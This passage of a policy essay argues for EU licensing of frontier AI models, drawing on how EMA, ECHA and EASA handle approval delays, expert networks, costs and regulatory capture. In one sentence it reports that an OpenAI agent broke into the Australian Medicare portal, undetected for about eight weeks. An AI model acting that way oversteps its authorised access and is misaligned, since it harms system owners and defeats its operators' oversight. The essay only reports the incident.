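Even the 60 days for a type II variation are longer than the median stay at the top of Epoch's index. The AI Act partly solves this problem for high-risk systems that keep learning after they are sold. Changes don't trigger a new assessment if the provider described them in advance and the first assessment covered them. A frontier developer could similarly agree with the authority that it may fine-tune a model, for example to improve its writing, as long as the model's scores on a fixed set of dangerous tasks stay below a limit. It would need a new decision only if it went outside this plan.

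### What Europeans lose by waiting

The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the stricter US drug law of 1962 had more than halved the number of new drugs each year, and that patients had lost more from this than they gained. Critics replied that the number had fallen in other countries too, so the law could not be the only cause. But Peltzman had identified a real bias towards caution, because patients harmed by a bad drug can blame the authority that approved it, while those who would have benefited from a delayed drug often never find out.

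The drug industry makes a similar complaint about Europe today. CRA's *Europe’s Pharmaceutical Innovation Gap*, a consultancy report on the website of the German industry association vfa, finds that a substantial share of the new medicines approved in the United States between 2016 and 2025 did not get EU authorisation. Some companies may never have applied, so this doesn't prove the EU was too slow or too strict. AI developers might also skip Europe or release their models there last.

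EMA isn't the main cause of delay for many patients. EFPIA, the European pharmaceutical industry federation, mostly blames slow national decisions on prices and reimbursement, according to Calea Europeană's *EFPIA, după adoptarea pachetului farmaceutic al UE*. Frontier models don't need such decisions, so developers could offer a model to every European customer on the day of approval. Any delay by the authority would therefore delay users' access by the same amount.

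They would still have the previous model, however, and lose only the difference between the two. That difference is small for someone drafting emails but could be large for a hospital's security team. A conditional authorisation would help in cases like the hospital's.

### What an authority can find in the time

The case for delay is that assessments find problems. EMA reports that in 2025 the CHMP gave seven negative opinions and companies withdrew another 20 applications, mostly because they had too little data. About one in five of the applications that reached an outcome therefore failed. Some of these medicines may have been good. For example, the CHMP rejected Rezurock, a treatment for a complication of transplants, but changed its mind in January 2026 after a re-examination.

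Sometimes the delay itself protects people. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The drug was already popular in Europe, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA official in charge, found the safety data poor and kept asking for more. She didn't know that the drug harmed unborn children, but doctors in Germany and Australia had discovered this by the end of 1961, and the company withdrew its application a few months later. Europe could learn from American experience with AI models in the same way. This would work for faults that harm a model's own users, but it wouldn't protect Europeans from someone abroad using the model to attack them.

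Faults in AI models can take weeks to discover. OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover that one of its agents had broken into the Australian Medicare portal, which is longer than the median leading model keeps its lead. At the present pace, a developer may replace a model before anyone discovers its fault, and the replacement may have the same fault.

Five months in a queue delays users' access to a model as much as five months of expert examination, but achieves much less. An AI authority should therefore publish how long it spends on each assessment and how long developers take to answer its questions, as EMA does with clock stops.

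The law must also settle what happens if the authority misses its deadline. Under US law in 1960, a drug application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected, which is why Kelsey had to keep declaring the thalidomide file incomplete. Automatic approval would be reasonable for a minor change to a model, as it is for type IB variations. It would be reckless for a new frontier model, because developers could get a dangerous model approved by applying when the authority was busy.

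## Who should decide, and with whose expertise?

An authority's speed depends a lot on who takes the final decision and how many experts prepare it. EASA decides itself, the Commission decides on the advice of EMA and ECHA, and other bodies issue the certificates under ENISA's schemes. EU law and the small number of AI experts in European public service limit which of these arrangements could work for frontier AI.

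### What an agency may decide

The Meroni doctrine, which dates from a 1958 judgment, limits the powers that EU institutions can hand to other bodies. *Eroding Meroni* (Simoncini, 2025) explains that the Court of Justice allowed them to delegate "clearly defined executive powers" that courts can review, but not discretion wide enough to make policy. The court has since relaxed this somewhat. It ruled that a financial agency may restrict short selling (bets on falling share prices) in an emergency, because the law sets detailed conditions for doing so (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The power of the European Securities and Markets Authority*, 2014). But in 2024 it confirmed that an agency can't settle the fundamental questions of a policy, which require balancing conflicting aims. An AI agency could therefore probably decide whether a model meets a precise safety requirement, but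 the doctrine favours leaving value judgments to the Commission, such as how much risk of a catastrophe Europeans should accept in return for a better model.

Technical and discretionary questions are hard to separate in practice. In the 2024 case, the court found that the technical and discretionary parts of a Spanish bank's rescue plan were "inextricably linked". Simoncini argues that complex technical assessments may involve value judgments, and that agencies should be allowed to make them once lawmakers have set the priorities. For AI, Parliament and the Council would have to write an acceptable level of risk into the law, and nobody yet knows how to express one.

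Private certifiers are even less suited to settling political questions, as the dispute over the EU's cloud scheme suggests.

Even if the Commission makes the final decision, it may simply approve what the agency proposes. In the Spanish case, it approved the agency's plan less than an hour after the agency adopted it.

### How often the Commission disagrees

For medicines, the Commission has nearly always followed the opinion of EMA's committee. Gehring and Krapohl (2007), in *Supranational regulatory agencies between independence and control*, report that none of the Commission's proposals up to May 2001 departed from the committee's opinion, and they knew of no later case. The member states' representatives rejected none of the 262 authorisation decisions and handled 253 of them in writing, without meeting.

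These figures are old, but the reasons for them still largely apply. The Commission had no scientific staff of its own to recheck the committee's work. If it disagreed, it had to explain why, and the company could sue. National governments also found it awkward to attack an opinion that experts from their own medicines agencies had helped to write.

There have been exceptions since. Pink Sheet's *European Commission defends non-approval of orphan drug amid claims of "favouritism"* reports that the Commission refused a French company's medicine for a rare disease against the advice of both the CHMP and the member states' committee. The medicine appears to be Orphacol, a liver drug, and the EU's General Court annulled the refusal in 2013. In the Translarna case, the Commission sent a negative opinion back to the CHMP but eventually followed the CHMP's advice. An analyst quoted in pharmaphorum's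 *EU rules PTC’s Duchenne drug can stay on the market* said that sending the opinion back was unprecedented as far as she knew.

The Commission also usually follows ECHA's committees. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances*, internal guidelines tell officials to do so in principle. The Commission can depart from an opinion only if it gets another one from the same committee or has other evidence of at least equal weight. The Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions work, understood that the Commission had never relied on such evidence. That seems inconsistent with the lead chromates refusal of 2022, which contradicted SEAC, but departures are clearly rare. The Commission said that almost all the opinions had been positive and that it feared lawsuits if it refused applications despite them.

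Even when the Commission agreed with the experts, it took a long time to decide. Drafting a decision took 14.5 months on average, against a legal limit of three. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* adds that some cases took up to 54 months from the opinions to the final decision. The Commission's explanations included the number of applications, disagreements among member states and new court judgments. It also acknowledged that the unusual practice of having two departments draft each decision together required internal discussions. An AI law could at least avoid that problem by making one department responsible.

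### Lecanemab

Lecanemab, sold as Leqembi, is an antibody for early Alzheimer's disease. The European Medicines Agency's *Approval of the marketing authorisation for Leqembi (lecanemab)* (2024) describes a trial of 1,795 people. After 18 months, symptoms had worsened by 1.21 points in patients on the drug and 1.66 in those on placebo, on a scale from 0 to 18. Some patients on the drug had swelling or bleeding in the brain. In July 2024 the agency's human medicines committee (CHMP) concluded that the small benefit did not outweigh the risk, and recommended refusing authorisation.

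The company asked for a re-examination and stopped seeking approval for the patients at highest risk, those with two copies of the ApoE4 gene. Among the remaining 1,521 people in the trial, the difference in symptoms was slightly larger, at 0.53 points, and 8.9% of treated patients had brain swelling, compared with 12.6% in the whole trial. On 14 November the CHMP recommended approval for this smaller group, with regular brain scans and a programme to control who gets the drug.

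In January 2025 the Commission asked the CHMP to consider safety information that had appeared since November, and whether the wording of the safety measures was clear enough. BioCentury's *Safety of Alzheimer’s therapy again under scrutiny at EMA’s CHMP* (2025) called this an uncommon move. By the end of February the committee had replied that its opinion didn't need to change. It had adopted the opinion by majority vote but confirmed it by consensus, according to *Marketing authorisation for lecanemab for the treatment of early Alzheimer’s disease* (2025), a letter from the patient organisation Alzheimer Europe.

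The member states' representatives could not reach a qualified majority on 21 March. Alzheimer Europe's *After Appeal Committee “no opinion” on lecanemab* (2025) reports that an appeal committee met on 7 April and could not reach one either, so the decision went back to the Commission. Eisai and Biogen's *Leqembi (lecanemab) is the first medicine that slows progression* (2025) announced the authorisation on 15 April. That was 152 days after the CHMP's opinion, although this stage should take no more than 67.

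The Commission's question looks like useful scrutiny. New safety evidence is a good reason to ask the experts again, and they answered within about a month. The following seven weeks look mostly like delay, because two rounds of voting produced no decision and the Commission reached the same position the CHMP had taken in November. EMA had already made the change that did most to protect patients, which was to exclude those with two copies of the gene.

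Whether a half-point benefit on an 18-point scale is worth a risk of brain bleeding isn't a purely scientific question, and governments have a vote so that they can disagree about such things. But when they deadlock, patients and the company don't learn what would have changed anyone's mind. Lecanemab's 85 extra days are also longer than the median time a leading AI model keeps its lead. An AI law could let the Commission send an opinion back once, with a deadline, and require governments that oppose an authorisation to publish their reasons.

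### The experts behind each agency

In the mid-2020s EMA had about 900 staff, EASA about 800, ECHA about 600 and ENISA little more than 100. The Commission said in 2025 that the AI Office had more than 125 staff. The Office also promotes AI research and works on the rules for ordinary AI systems, so only some of its staff supervise frontier models. In 2024 ENISA had a budget of around €25 million and EMA had roughly €480 million, about nine tenths of it from companies' fees. The AI Office doesn't charge developers for examining their models.

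The difference is greater than it appears from staff numbers, because national agencies do most of the reading of applications for EMA. Gehring and Krapohl put the average application at about 250,000 pages, and EMA's CHMP can draw on thousands of experts across Europe. ECHA's committees also draw on experts nominated by member states. ENISA relies on working groups and outside laboratories, while EASA does more of the work itself.

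The AI Office has a Scientific Panel of up to 60 independent experts, but they serve as individuals, usually alongside other jobs, without the support of national agencies.

Gehring and Krapohl argued that EMA would be weaker if independent scientists replaced national regulators on its medicines committee, as the European Parliament had wanted. No individual can read 250,000 pages, and the few members from outside the national agencies had to rely on private institutes that the drug industry might be funding. Experts who are more independent of governments could therefore depend more on companies. By the same reasoning, giving the Scientific Panel's current members a staff would help more than adding another 60 professors.

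### Could AI have a network like EMA's?

When EMA opened in 1995, it could build on national agencies that had assessed drugs for decades. No national agency has comparable experience with AI. Most people who have trained frontier models work for the companies that sell them, and public authorities can't match what those companies pay. Pavlidis (2025), in *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, asks whether the EU needs a dedicated agency and argues that a stronger one would help Europe secure its technological sovereignty. But setting up an agency wouldn't by itself provide the experts to staff it.

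The shortage may be less severe than it looks, because an assessor doesn't need to be able to build the product. CHMP members need to recognise a badly designed trial, but they don't invent drugs. Similarly, an AI assessor needs to notice that a developer tested the wrong version of a model or gave up on an attack too early. Academics, security testers and former employees of AI companies can do much of this.

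Drug companies also know more about their own products than regulators do. But regulators see every company's files, including those for failed products, and learn by comparing them. By June 2003, EMA's committee had 146 guidelines in force, which told companies what evidence the committee expected. An AI authority could build the same kind of knowledge, but only once it started receiving applications. It would know least in its first few years, when its decisions would also set precedents.

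Novelli and colleagues suggest starting at national level, where a member state could set up a "competence centre" inside an existing authority. One example is Germany's financial regulator, which has long experience of supervising banks' machine-learning models. Computer scientists and lawyers would work on cases together at the centre. Models that assess loans are very different from frontier models, but the regulator already knows how to question a company about a model.

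The network wouldn't need a strong team in every country. Even in medicines, committee members from small agencies rely heavily on the rapporteur. Four or five good national teams could take turns leading assessments, with a second team checking the work, as happens at EMA. These teams would need access to models and enough computing power to run their own tests.

Private evaluators could fill some of the gaps. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people, and notes that Anthropic already gives METR researchers nearly the same access as its employees. Lorica, who describes himself as cautious about new regulation, also points out that before the financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top grades to bad securities while being paid by the banks that sold them. An authority could hire private evaluators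 to run tests and have its own assessors judge the results, but it would still need a few people skilled enough to tell when an evaluator was wrong.

### A billion dollars, and who can afford it

A common objection to licensing is that it protects established companies. At Hinton's figure of about a billion dollars per drug, a developer releasing three major models a year would pay about $3 billion annually. The largest companies might be able to afford that, but a start-up couldn't, so incumbents might even welcome the rule. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out.

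Hinton's figure is a poor guide to what an AI licence would cost. Most of the cost of testing a drug comes from years of patient trials, which AI developers wouldn't need. OpenAI's review of its agents' logs may be a closer comparison. OpenAI says this costs more than $500,000 a day, which would come to more than $180 million over a full year, but a small developer would have far fewer logs to review.

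A threshold would exempt most small companies. Training a model with 10^25 operations costs millions of dollars in computing power alone, so a new company would normally have serious investors before it needed a licence. The burden would be heaviest for medium-sized developers just above the threshold. For example, the French company Mistral might have to do nearly as many tests as Google with a fraction of the revenue.

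Fee waivers would help smaller developers only a little. EMA charges small companies less for advice and lets them postpone some other fees, but the fees are a small part of the cost of approval. Free use of public test environments would probably save smaller developers more.

### Capture

Regulatory capture, in which an authority comes to serve the companies it supervises, can happen without bribery, simply because officials spend most of their time with those companies. Applied Clinical Trials reports complaints about the confidential scientific advice EMA gives companies before they apply for approval. Critics say this advice makes the agency a co-developer of medicines it later has to judge. The European Ombudsman advised EMA to manage these contacts carefully and be more open about them.

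Early advice would be at least as valuable for AI, where developers and regulators are still working out which tests are informative. An authority could reduce the danger by assigning the advice and the assessment of the application to different people, and by publishing the advice once it has made its decision. That separation would be hard to maintain at first because there are so few experts.

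Published assessments also make regulatory capture easier to detect. Each month the European Medicines Agency lists the medicines it is evaluating, and it publishes a summary of each positive opinion on the Friday after the committee meets, so outside researchers can object before the Commission decides. An AI authority would have to withhold details that could help attackers, but it could still explain which evidence persuaded it.

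Conflict-of-interest rules in medicines can be enforced in court, but companies have been the ones to enforce them. According to Investigate Europe, the Court of Justice ruled against EMA over conflicts of interest among experts who had worked on Hopveus, a drug for alcohol dependency. In a similar dispute over the cancer drug Aplidin, the Commission conceded before the final judgment, and EMA had to assess the drug again.

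Both companies were challenging refusals. Gehring and Krapohl note that patients and doctors can rarely challenge an approval in the EU courts, because they usually can't show that it affects them directly and individually. A careless refusal is therefore more likely to end up in court than a careless approval, which gives cautious officials a reason to approve. Member states can challenge approvals, as Sweden did over lead chromates, but an AI law shouldn't rely on them to do so. The law could give consumer groups and independent researchers a right to request a re-examination.

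Strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude many of the best AI experts, because they have often worked for a leading developer, hold shares in one or depend on one for research access. It seems sensible to bar experts from holding shares in any developer and, for a few years after they leave a company, from assessing its models. But excluding everyone who has ever worked in the industry would leave too few people who understand the evidence.

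### Developers that stay away

Most of the leading developers are outside the EU and could respond to a licensing rule by not applying for a licence. Some companies have already delayed or withheld products in Europe over other rules. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after launching it in the United States and Britain, after the Irish data protection authority raised questions. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text) in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Its licence for the Llama 3.2 image models then excluded companies based in the EU, though Europeans could still use products that others built with the models.

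Google's delay was short, perhaps because the EU has about 450 million people and many rich businesses. Developers of the most capable models would probably apply eventually, since most testing costs don't depend on the number of customers. They would be more likely to skip a European release for minor models or ones that better models will replace within months.

A developer can also put pressure on the authority by threatening to withhold a model. It could say that European hospitals will have weaker defences against hackers unless it gets its licence by Friday. The Commission would be more exposed to this pressure than an agency like EASA, because it also negotiates trade with the United States and worries about Europe's competitiveness. This is a good reason to give an agency the final decision on any question that the law can define precisely enough.

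If a developer withheld a model from Europe, the EU would get no application for it and so might know less about it than about models sold there, although people abroad could still use it against Europeans. The EU could reduce this problem by requiring any developer that sells a model in Europe to share its safety evidence on more capable models it sells elsewhere. For developers that sell nothing in Europe, the EU would have to rely on foreign evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute.
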